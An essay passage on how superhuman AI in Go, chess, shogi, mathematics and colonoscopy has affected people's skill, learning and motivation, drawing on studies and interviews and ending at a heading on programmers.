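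To find out whether engines teach this kind of understanding, researchers would need to assign some players to study with an engine and others to study the same material for the same number of hours with a teacher. Retesting both groups a few months later would show whether they had kept what they learned.

Players' own accounts are not enough to show that they have learned from AI. TuesdayBornWhale describes an amateur who reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how AI had helped him improve. TuesdayBornWhale looked through the player's games and concluded that he had cheated in all of them. Many players who cheat this way apparently believe that they are still making their own decisions and learning from them. They feel more competent as their rank rises, but they may play no better without the engine. TuesdayBornWhale also knows players who have clearly learned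 from AI, but has not yet worked out what they do differently.

### Access to strong training

Before engines, players improved by studying professionals' games and discussing them with others. Shin and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this gave high-ranked players an advantage, because they could discuss the latest strategies with other strong players. A professional without such contacts can now consult an engine stronger than any of those players.

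Engines have also become cheaper. According to Choi and colleagues, the first commercial chess computer cost $200 in 1977, or about $1,000 in today's money, whereas the strong Go engines were free from the start, though players still need a good computer to run them. Lower-ranked professionals improved more, which fits the idea that engines have made good training easier to get, but the difference is small.

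Engines may help women in particular if women had fewer chances to train with the top men. Kim Chae-young's playoff win after studying with an engine is encouraging, but one career cannot show whether the gap between men and women has narrowed. Researchers could find out by grading women's and men's moves before and after 2017, as Choi and colleagues did for younger and older players.

### Chess computers as training partners

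Chess computers spread more slowly than Go engines, so researchers can compare players who had them with players who didn't. Players in Western Europe could get chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players couldn't until 1989. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka used this difference in *Training with AI* (2023), examining the results of about 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000.

According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the findings, access to chess computers improved results only for players who were weaker than the computers. Gaessler and Piezunka think the computers helped mainly by substituting for scarce human training partners. They were an imperfect substitute because they did not make human mistakes, which chess players also have to learn to exploit. Soviet and Western European players differed in more than their access to computers, so some of the improvement may have other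 causes.

The results for Go fit this pattern. Crazy Stone was weaker than the professionals and did not help them. Modern engines are stronger than any professional, and they helped players at every level. Apparently a training partner can be useful even when it is much stronger than the player, at least for professionals, who can work out much of what an engine doesn't explain.

### Learning from losses and from wins

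Amateurs may find it harder to learn from an engine. Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (2024). Players were much more likely to request AI analysis of their games after a success than after a failure. But feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. Perhaps players review wins for confirmation and become overconfident, but review losses to find mistakes they can correct.

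Riedl and Bogert found that stronger online chess players asked for AI feedback more often, were more likely to ask after a failure, and learned more from it. As a result, access to AI widened the gap between strong and weak players. Choi and colleagues found that AI slightly narrowed the gap among Go professionals. The two findings are compatible because even the lowest-ranked professionals have spent years learning how to study, unlike many online chess players. Riedl and Bogert also found that access to AI feedback reduced the variety of players' strategies, much as engines did in Go.

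The players chose which games to review, so part of the difference between reviewing losses and wins may come from how serious they were about improving. A randomised trial in chess clubs provides better evidence on this point because the researchers controlled how players could get help.

### Age and winning in shogi

In *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, the economists Eiji Yamamura and Ryohei Hayashi examined professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019. Players' chances of winning fell steadily from the age of 20. After AI spread, they fell faster with age, but only among players with high innate ability. Among players of the same age, innate ability came to matter less, which Yamamura and Hayashi take as a sign that AI can partly substitute for talent.

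The results agree with those for Go, where younger professionals gained more from engines than older ones. But Yamamura and Hayashi studied who won, not how well they played. Shogi professionals cannot all win more often, even if they all improve, because one player's win is another's loss. A 45-year-old may make better moves than he did ten years ago and still lose more games if his younger opponents have improved faster.

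## Whether players kept their will to play

Professionals now play better openings than they did before engines, but people can get better at a game and still stop enjoying it. The ideal evidence about motivation would be counts of how many people took up or quit Go, chess and shogi before and after machines beat the top players. Such counts are scarce, and the best-documented cases are a few famous players who explained their choices in interviews.

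### Lee Sedol's reasons

Lee Sedol's retirement is the best-known example of a champion giving up because of AI, but he had other reasons too. He retired in November 2019, at 36, more than three years after AlphaGo beat him. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* reports that he had hinted at retiring that March, after losing a special match to the Chinese champion Ke Jie. He was also in conflict with the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea. According to TNW's *World champion Go player retires* (2019), he had quit the association in May 2016 over its use of membership fees and was suing to recover the fees he had paid. Futurism adds that he could not join the professional leagues in China or Japan.

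Lee's quarrels with the Korean Go association began long before AlphaGo. *History of Topics 2009* (2009), a chronicle by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, records that he also announced his retirement in 2009, during a dispute with the Korean association over its share of players' international prize money. He later came back. AI may therefore have prompted a decision that he had been close to making for other reasons.

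CNN reported that Lee also expected to lose the first game of his 2019 farewell match against HanDol, a South Korean program, even with a two-stone handicap. He won that game and lost the next two.

In later interviews, Lee Se-dol spoke less about being unable to win and more about what Go had been for. The Decoder reports that in July 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI had "meant my entire world was collapsing". That March, in an interview covered in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he made the answer-sheet comparison that he repeated to Michelle Kim in 2026. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes his memoir, in which he asks what a professional's role is "in a game with a predetermined answer". In August 2026 he told 연지안, a reporter for the South Korean newspaper Financial News, that he was the first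 person to lose his job to AI. He laughed as he said it. The tournaments had continued, and nobody had dismissed him.

Lee believed that AI could make people better at Go, but he still saw no reason to keep playing himself. In *8 years later* (2024), a post for Google's blog, he wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. Google owns DeepMind and has an interest in publishing favorable remarks about AI, but Lee repeated the point at a conference in September 2026. According to 장, he said there that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they study AI.

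He has kept working since he retired, lecturing, writing books and designing board games. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes a five-part television series in which he tries jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. This resembles the advice of Abramson and colleagues that people whose goal really is out of reach should find another.

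### Players who carried on

Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost all five of his formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015, five months before Lee's match. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he said that losing had been very hard and that the program was so stable it seemed like a wall. But he also said that all professionals lose many games, and that he would study these and perhaps change how he played. He then became an adviser to DeepMind, which gave him an unusual reason to stay interested and let him observe AlphaGo more closely than any other player could.

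Ke Jie was 19 when he lost to AlphaGo in May 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that he called the program "the God of Go". He kept competing, and beat Lee in 2019. But in 2021 he told a Chinese news outlet that seeing the same openings again and again was "very tiring and painful", according to the feature by Michelle Kim that Griffin reprints. His complaint suggests that he enjoyed at least part of the game less, which his career record alone would not show.

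Engines also made some of the players' experience worthless. Kim Chae-young, who studies with KataGo, told Michelle Kim that her intuition had turned out to be wrong and that she "needed time to abandon everything" she had learned. Abandoning what one has learned must be harder for a player in their thirties who is known for a certain style than for a teenager. Lee was famous for inventing provocative openings, the part of the game that engines changed most.

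Shin Jin-seo was a teenager when AlphaGo beat Lee. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours studying with an engine, which he likens to an ascetic practice. Like Lee, he knows that the best human is no longer the best player, but he draws the opposite conclusion. "AI gives me a reason to keep improving," he told Michelle Kim. A champion usually has no stronger player to catch up with, but an engine gives him one. After his 2026 match against KataGo, Shin told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that players should work out positions in their own way instead of just memorizing the engine's moves, and that he wanted to win ten major titles.

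The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that many other professionals also choose to practise against KataGo. Strong engines usually beat them even with a handicap, so they would probably avoid these games if repeated defeat by a machine were enough to make people helpless. They may not mind losing because they are paid for their results against other people, which their effort still affects.

Chess champions have been even calmer. Garry Kasparov kept playing for eight years after he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. According to The Decoder, he has said that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players, and Magnus Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his hero. But chess players had more time to get used to the idea of losing to a computer. Computers were beating grandmasters years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Lee expected to win by a landslide and learned within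 a week that he was wrong.

### Two views of Go as an art

Lee thought AI had stopped Go from being an art. Chou Chun-hsun, a world champion from Taiwan, had expected the reverse. He said in the European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo* (2016) that Go was culture and art, not sport, and that defeat by a computer should return it "to where it belongs". He thought people should play for the benefits and joy Go gives them as well as to win tournaments.

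The two men seem to have meant different things by art. For Lee, an artist creates something new that moves other people, and a machine can create it first. Chou was thinking of what a player gets from playing, which a machine cannot take away unless the player stops caring. Chou's view does more to protect the motivation of amateurs, who never expected to discover anything, than that of professionals who chose their career in order to make discoveries.

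Half a year after Lee's match, Kim Ouweleen interviewed 16 leading European players for *AlphaGo and the future of go* (2016). Their feelings were similarly mixed, but none spoke of giving up. Thomas Debarre of France regretted that "cold winning statistics" would replace the romantic part of the game, but was more curious than sad. Artem Kachanovskyi of Ukraine compared playing AlphaGo to playing football against a perfect robot, which might be interesting once or twice.

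These interviews have an obvious weakness because Ouweleen spoke to top players who were still active, and did so before anyone could buy or download a superhuman engine. Journalists seldom interview players who have quietly stopped going to tournaments. Jang Kang-myeong, a South Korean writer, interviewed both former and current professionals for a book about Go after AlphaGo, which Librairie Coréenne describes as a warning to other industries. His sample is better, but only a count of the players who left can show how common leaving is.

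### Earlier retirement in shogi

In the clearest study of retirement, Yamamura and Hayashi concluded that the spread of AI caused shogi professionals to retire from active play earlier in their careers.

This doesn't show that the players lost their will to play. Shogi professionals who keep losing drop through the ranks and eventually have to retire. Older players began to lose more often as younger ones learned from AI, so some may have had to leave when they wanted to stay. Others may have left before they had to, because they disliked studying with a machine or saw no future in competing. To separate these groups, researchers would have to compare players of the same age, rank and recent results before and after AI spread, and count only those who left while they still had the right to play.

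No comparable study of Go professionals appears to exist, and simply comparing their ages before and after 2016 would be misleading. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), a collection of graded games, shows that the average age of players was between 30 and 50 before 1990 and then fell quickly to below 30. Players in their twenties have played most of the games in this century. The shift to younger players therefore came before AlphaGo, and Lee, at 36, was older than most of his opponents. A researcher who found more retirements among players over 35 after 2016 would first have to account for this earlier trend.

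### How many people play

Several people have said that AlphaGo made Go more popular. Lee wrote in his post for Google that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says the publicity created new interest. Pavol Lisy, a Slovak professional, told Ouweleen that a stranger had recognized him on the street from a television interview about AlphaGo. Ali Jabarin of Israel noticed a "small boost" in new players.

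None of them gives a figure, and most describe publicity in the months around the match. People who try Go after reading about it in a newspaper may soon stop playing. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that Ke Jie's match prompted apocalyptic predictions on social media in China, which is evidence of attention but not of people playing. In 2026 Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he hoped to restore the vitality of the Go world, so any boom in South Korea had apparently not lasted.

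Interest in Go can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Asia Business Daily's *'The Glory' Song Hye-kyo, Meticulously Preparing Revenge While Playing Baduk* describes how a Netflix drama about a woman who uses Go to get close to her enemies brought the game new admirers in South Korea in 2023. Universities asked for lectures, and the Korea Baduk Association sent professionals to give them. Anyone who measured AlphaGo's effect by comparing surveys from 2015 and 2023 would wrongly include these new admirers.

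The number of professional Go games per year in the database *PGD* (2022) has grown roughly exponentially. Part of this growth is real, because organizers founded new leagues in this century and held more tournaments for women. The rest appears only because the database lacks many early games. The growth began well before AlphaGo, and it reflects how many events sponsors will pay for more than how many people want to become professionals. But it is evidence against the fear that nobody would organize human tournaments once machines had won.

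That fear was common in shogi. Yamamura and Hayashi quote a professional, Shuji Sato, who said in 1996 that he could only pray that AI would never win, because demand for professionals would disappear if it did. They report that AI instead made professional shogi more popular, and mention a tournament in which professionals and AI programs played as teams. But around the same time, in 2016, Sota Fujii turned professional at the age of 14 and won his first 29 games, a record that attracted enormous attention in Japan. He would probably have been a celebrity without AI, so it is hard to know how much of the new interest came from AI.

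Chess is the best evidence that a game can grow long after machines have mastered it. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue's victory, though that figure counts registered accounts, many of which are hardly used. Much of the growth followed the 2020 lockdowns, the release of the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* that year, and the rise of players who stream their games. Engines evidently did not prevent this growth, but there is little reason to think they caused it.

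Better data would track the same people over time. A Go server could report how many members play at least once a month, how many new members still play a year later, and how these numbers differ by age and strength. If superhuman engines discourage ambitious players most, strong young amateurs should have quit at a higher rate than casual players after 2017. The total number of players could hide this loss if enough beginners joined to replace those who quit.

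### Why people watch people

Hardly anyone watches chess engines play each other, although they play better than any human and their games are free to watch. Vazquez Nuñez, a Go teacher who has written about AI in the Go world, puts the audience for the yearly Computer Chess Championship at no more than a few hundred people at a time. Human chess has become something like an e-sport. If spectators mainly wanted to see the best possible moves, more of them would watch engines than humans.

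Human games can give fans several things that engine games lack. Fans know the players, and a mistake or a comeback can change the course of the game. Kim Dae-hui, an amateur whom Michelle Kim interviewed, enjoys watching two people respond to each other's choices. Park Jeong-sang has a separate complaint, that AI games are too complex to follow. Organizers could find out which of these matters most by showing fans games between programs that make human-like mistakes. If fans enjoyed the games until they learned that no human was playing, they care about the players as well as about having an exciting game they can follow.

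A machine can attract a huge audience when it plays a person and the outcome is uncertain, as AlphaGo did against Lee. Engines can also make human games easier to enjoy. Broadcasters often show an engine's evaluation beside the board, so viewers who can't judge the position themselves can see immediately when the champion has given up a winning position.

Spectators' preferences protect professionals' income and probably some of their pride, but not every reason to play. Lee had an audience when he retired, and it could not give him back the chance to discover moves that no one had seen. Amateurs usually have no audience. Kachanovskyi thought that Go was for humans and much more fun to play against them. That pleasure depends on opponents choosing their own moves.

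### An online school where students used AI

Amateurs with a computer engine sometimes let it choose their moves even when there is nothing to win. In 2020, Vazquez Nuñez began reviewing games for an online Go school that had reopened to meet pandemic demand. The school ran a practice league without ratings or prizes, so the teachers did not expect cheating. They soon noticed students playing better than the teachers could. In some games, both players chose the engine's top moves from beginning to end.

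Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. Some confessed in private, and Vazquez Nuñez later interviewed many of them. Most had sat down to play a normal game, got stuck on a hard or annoying move, and glanced at the engine already running on a second monitor. They were mainly curious or lazy. Others were afraid of looking weak in front of the school. Some of these allowed themselves any move that the engine rated as losing fewer than a certain number of points, which let them feel they were choosing.

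All the students who talked about control believed they had kept it. They said they still made artistic decisions and could think and improve for themselves, and that the engine helped them fulfil their potential. Vazquez Nuñez thinks they were fooling themselves, because a move looks natural once the engine has shown it.

These students still wanted to play. They joined a school, turned up for games and cared what others thought of them. But many of them lacked persistence and stopped thinking when the game became difficult. This is substitution, and it required only a bot better than the person using it, not a superhuman engine. Fredrik Blomback, a Swedish player, told Ouweleen in August 2016 that people were already using bots widely on the server KGS, before anyone could download a superhuman engine.

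The account is one teacher's testimony about one school. Vazquez Nuñez is openly pessimistic about AI in Go. The estimates rest on the teachers' judgment of which games looked suspicious, and a small rate of error can inflate the share of students who cheated "at least once". Suppose that the teachers reviewed 20 games by each student and wrongly suspected 2 percent of honest games. They would then suspect

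1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33 percent

of honest students at least once. The estimate for habitual use is safer, because teachers would rarely suspect the same honest student again and again by accident. On the other hand, they would miss most students who looked up a single move. The confessions show that the behavior was real and give a plausible account of why students did it, but half is a rough guess, and people who learn Go online during a pandemic may differ from people who learn it in a club.

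### Cameras, detection and norms

Vazquez Nuñez found that simple camera checks stopped almost all AI use in the important online tournaments of the pandemic, even though a determined cheat could easily have got around them. Threats and fair-play committees had done much less. This makes sense if most players use AI on impulse. Looking at a second monitor takes no effort, but fooling a camera takes planning, and a player who has planned can hardly tell himself that he was only curious. However, nobody assigned the cameras at random. Players may also have behaved better in these tournaments because more people were watching, and any count would miss those who hid their AI use well.

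Chess sites depend more on software. They compare a player's moves with an engine's and can close the accounts of players whose results are implausibly good. Vazquez Nuñez believes that this reduces AI use in online chess, and that cheating is a bigger problem in Go because servers and organizers rarely punish anyone. In 2018 the referee of the online European Team Championship disqualified a player for using AI, but the player's team appealed and won. According to Vazquez Nuñez, organizers learned that accusing someone would cause them trouble and probably fail. The strong stigma against cheating also made people hesitate to accuse anyone on statistical evidence.

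Detection software is also better at catching habitual users than people who consult an engine once. Suppose a player looks up one move and avoids a mistake that would have lost her five percentage points. Her average loss over her first 50 moves falls by 5/50, or 0.1 points per move, which is far too little to distinguish from a good day. The young professional who confessed to cheating improved her average by more than ten times as much. Automatic detection would probably have caught the school's habitual users but not the students who looked up a single move when they got stuck.

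The harm also affects people who never use AI. Lukas Krämer, a German player, told Ouweleen that he loved Go as a direct confrontation between two minds, and that even the suspicion of cheating ruined it. Nikola Mitić of Serbia recalled that when strong chess programs became available for home computers, many people stopped playing online and went to clubs instead. He hoped Go players would do the same.

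## Evidence from work: mathematicians, doctors and programmers

Go fans want to watch people play, but people who pay for work usually want the result. A patient wants the doctor to find the tumour, a company wants software that runs, and mathematicians want to know whether a conjecture is true. A machine that supplies the result can surpass the people who do this work and also fulfil its purpose without them.

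The chance that an AI will solve a problem first can also make a long project a bad bet. In an invented example, an AI has a 40 percent chance each year of solving the problem a mathematician is working on. The chance that the problem is still open after *t* years is 0.6<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 77 percent after six months and 22 percent after three years. If she had a 20 percent chance of finding a proof after three years' work, her chance of finding it first is now about 4 percent. The chance of finishing first falls much less for a short project, so anyone who needs the credit has a reason to avoid the hardest problems.

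### What AI proved in 2026

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing belief in algebra, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

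On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says the proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step.

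In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted 13 famous problems solved in 2026, all with AI. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with AI. She adds that no human has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long.

### What mathematicians grieve for

Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal in 2022. After the October release, he cried so loudly that he woke his daughter. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." *菲尔兹奖得主深夜痛哭* (ifeng, 2026) reports that the manuscripts dealt with 16 problems he had raised in talks, courses, papers and grant applications throughout his career. The manuscripts came to more than 3,500 pages. He had meant to read them all, but didn't know where to start.

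The same account describes what he gained from a problem he never solved. As a young man he repeatedly tried to prove a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks. While working on a simpler version, he met Vincent Tassion, who became an important collaborator. A similar problem about magnets led him to work with Michael Aizenman, and he later used ideas from his failed attempts in other discoveries. A student can still attempt a problem after an AI has solved it, but she has less reason to spend years on it, and fewer people will want to join her.

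Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, also cried, during an interview with *Wired*. He told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would find theorems he had missed. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes had written it to people like him. He fears losing a connection with other people, which Deci and Ryan would call relatedness. He doesn't complain that he has become a worse mathematician or that the work is dull, and on some days he still finds the news exhilarating.

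News of an AI result seems to hurt most when it concerns a problem the person has worked on, as Tesser's model of comparison would predict. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that earlier AI results had impressed him, but a batch in the summer affected him personally. It included a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school, which had led to some of the work he is proudest of.

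Junior mathematicians have more practical worries. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project to teach mathematicians to use Lean, describes several in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). One PhD student was stuck on a small step in a proof, watched ChatGPT do it on the first attempt, and wondered what the point was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving research because of what research was about to become. Neither seems to have doubted their own ability, so their reaction is closer to resignation than to learned helplessness.

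Others got angry. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that some of them might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine reports that he couldn't get through a slide without a new wave of questions. The reaction was probably a sign that the audience still cared about mathematics.

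Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, the problem she cared about most. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes the messages she sent him that night. She was already reading the proof with the help of another AI model, and found it horribly written and full of "alien craziness". She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, which gave her a new problem to think about.

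### Refusing to use AI

Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, has said that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". He belongs to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians founded in September 2026. According to AHM's *Members*, people who join promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical texts that an AI wrote. They can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting an AI.

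In early October the association had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By October 21 it had 1,008, with 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About two thirds had chosen the stricter promise at both dates. The association is growing quickly but is still small. The United States alone has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, according to Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), and the association also accepts graduate students and people from other countries.

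Buzzard sorts his colleagues' reactions by the five stages of grief and puts the association under denial, though he says he doesn't mean this as criticism. The label fits badly because the stages are meant for a final loss, as Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* points out, and people who promise to go on finding their own proofs have not given up. The promise may even help them persist. The student in the earlier example planned on Sunday to work alone and then asked the AI on Monday. If she had promised publicly, she would have been more reluctant to ask and so more likely to keep to her plan.

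Refusing to use AI protects a mathematician's own practice, but it can't stop an AI from solving her problem first. The association condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation, and that protecting mathematicians' fun serves their careers more than the public. He also thinks a ban couldn't be enforced once anyone with a subscription can use AI to solve such problems. But he agrees that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better.

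### Bargaining over how results come out

A third group of mathematicians tried to influence how the labs release their results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that its members take no pay and have accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality.

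The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Where labs already have results, the group wants them to:

- release the results as soon as possible, as readable papers that credit earlier work
- publish the prompts, the cost, and the number of similar problems on which the model failed
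- pay for the work of understanding the proofs, through independent institutions that decide how to spend the money.

OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later. It disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and Moshkovitz's messages suggest that at least one important paper was far from readable. The group got a quick release and some of the disclosure it wanted, though OpenAI might have done the same without the group.

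The request for money matters most for motivation. A grant to explain an AI's proof gives a young mathematician paid work, and whether other people understand the proof depends on her effort.

### Excitement, and no longer being needed

Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics, even though AI has overtaken his own project. He had been leading an effort to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and in September he announced on his blog that Anthropic had done it first.

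After Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, several leading mathematicians met on a blog to work out why the conjecture was false, and they enjoyed it. They could do this only because the counterexample was short enough to study. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, calls the result "only a happy story". Amateurs may gain too. Thompson mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, who used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had defeated professionals for decades.

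Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He expects AI to surpass mathematicians at research very soon, but looks forward to reading what it proves. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that such predictions from a Fields medallist are bound to discourage people from entering the field. Tsimerman answered that people should be able to talk about things that are true but scary. They may both be right, since an accurate forecast can still discourage students.

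In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson writes that nobody will need him to prove a theorem again, and that if he does prove one, it will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification. He has lost the motive of being useful but can keep the intrinsic one. Relying on intrinsic motivation is easier for a tenured professor than for his graduate students, and he writes that he no longer has any idea what to tell them about careers.

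### Thurston's argument and the goalposts

Mathematicians who expect to remain useful often cite William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. He pointed to the reaction when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. He thought people disliked the proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

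Thurston also described what happened when he far outperformed his colleagues. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of splitting a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to stay out of it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed plenty of good questions remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which gave the results but did little to help readers think as he did. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his methods and left more for others to prove, and many people joined him.

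This is one man's memory of two fields that differed in other ways. But it is an unusually close precedent for 2026, and suggests that people are more likely to stay in a field if they can learn from whoever is ahead of them. If so, unreadable proofs would do more harm than readable ones, even if they settle the same questions.

Critics on social media say that mathematicians now talk about understanding only because machines have started beating them at proving theorems. Buzzard partly concedes this, writing that a few years ago many mathematicians would have happily agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But he replies that experts have known for decades that prize-winning proofs also bring a lot of new understanding. He borrows an example from Scholze about elliptic curves, equations whose rank measures how rich their solutions are. When Noam Elkies and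 Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, they explained the geometry behind it. The newer record curves of ranks 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

Buzzard is right about the history, since Thurston's essay is more than 30 years old, but the critics are right about how mathematicians made their careers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes colleagues who privately lament the obsession with being first to prove a theorem but feel bound in public to "prove theorems and shut up". According to Scientific American, any one of the summer's big AI results would have won a young mathematician a coveted job a few months earlier. Understanding was a real aim, but universities rewarded it mostly when it came with a new theorem.

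If AI makes theorems easy to prove, universities will have to find another way to reward understanding. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss this. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and prioritizing training and funding for people early in their careers.

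Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees that mathematicians are moving the goalposts but sees nothing wrong with it. If someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. He argues that mathematicians likewise decide which theorems matter and may change their minds when proofs become easy to produce. He also warns that resignation spreads from person to person, and that mathematicians can judge what matters only if many of them are still doing mathematics.

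His argument gives people a reason to continue, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay them. Thurston's argument also has a gap, because AI may become better than experts at explaining proofs. Moshkovitz was already asking a model to pull clear statements out of the October paper. People would still have to understand the proofs themselves, but they would need fewer human experts to help them.

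### Counting who leaves

Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to write or talk to a journalist. Nobody has yet published a count of mathematicians who quit because of AI, or a survey of mathematicians' motivation before and after the 2026 results.

A Scientific American reporter asked PhD students at the July congress whether they would push a button to stop AI from doing mathematics. Those who answered split roughly in half. The poll was informal and came before the biggest results, and students who go to conferences are probably keener than most. It also measured their opinion of AI rather than their desire to do mathematics, since a student might push the button because she loves proving theorems.

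Vakil says graduate programmes are accepting fewer students than in past years, but there have also been large funding cuts and fewer visas during his term. He fears talk of AI replacing mathematicians will become an excuse for more cuts. Applications would be a better measure of interest than admissions, because the number of places depends on funding. American doctoral programmes usually take applications in December and January, so the first large group to apply after the autumn's results will start in 2027. Researchers could compare applications in pure mathematics with those in fields that depend as much on grants and foreign students but have had fewer AI breakthroughs. They could also check whether mathematicians who stay are choosing shorter projects.

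Averages could hide large differences between people. Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor at MIT who does not use AI, sees a "class divide" between excited mathematicians at the top and worried ones with less secure jobs. Job security cannot be the whole explanation, since Duminil-Copin and Strogatz are also worried, and their jobs are about as secure as a mathematician's can be.

### Doctors who had used AI to find polyps

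Unlike mathematics, medicine has a measure of how well people work without AI, both before and after they start using it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

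| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

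But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Trials usually find that such systems raise detection, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than they had without it three months earlier. That difference could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. A better study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres and compare them with centres still waiting for it.

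Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget skills learned over 2,000 examinations. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest. That would be a loss of persistence, which reminders or a minimum inspection time might restore, whereas regaining lost skill would take practice. Recording how long doctors looked and where they pointed the camera would help distinguish the two.

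### Programmers' skill and enjoyment

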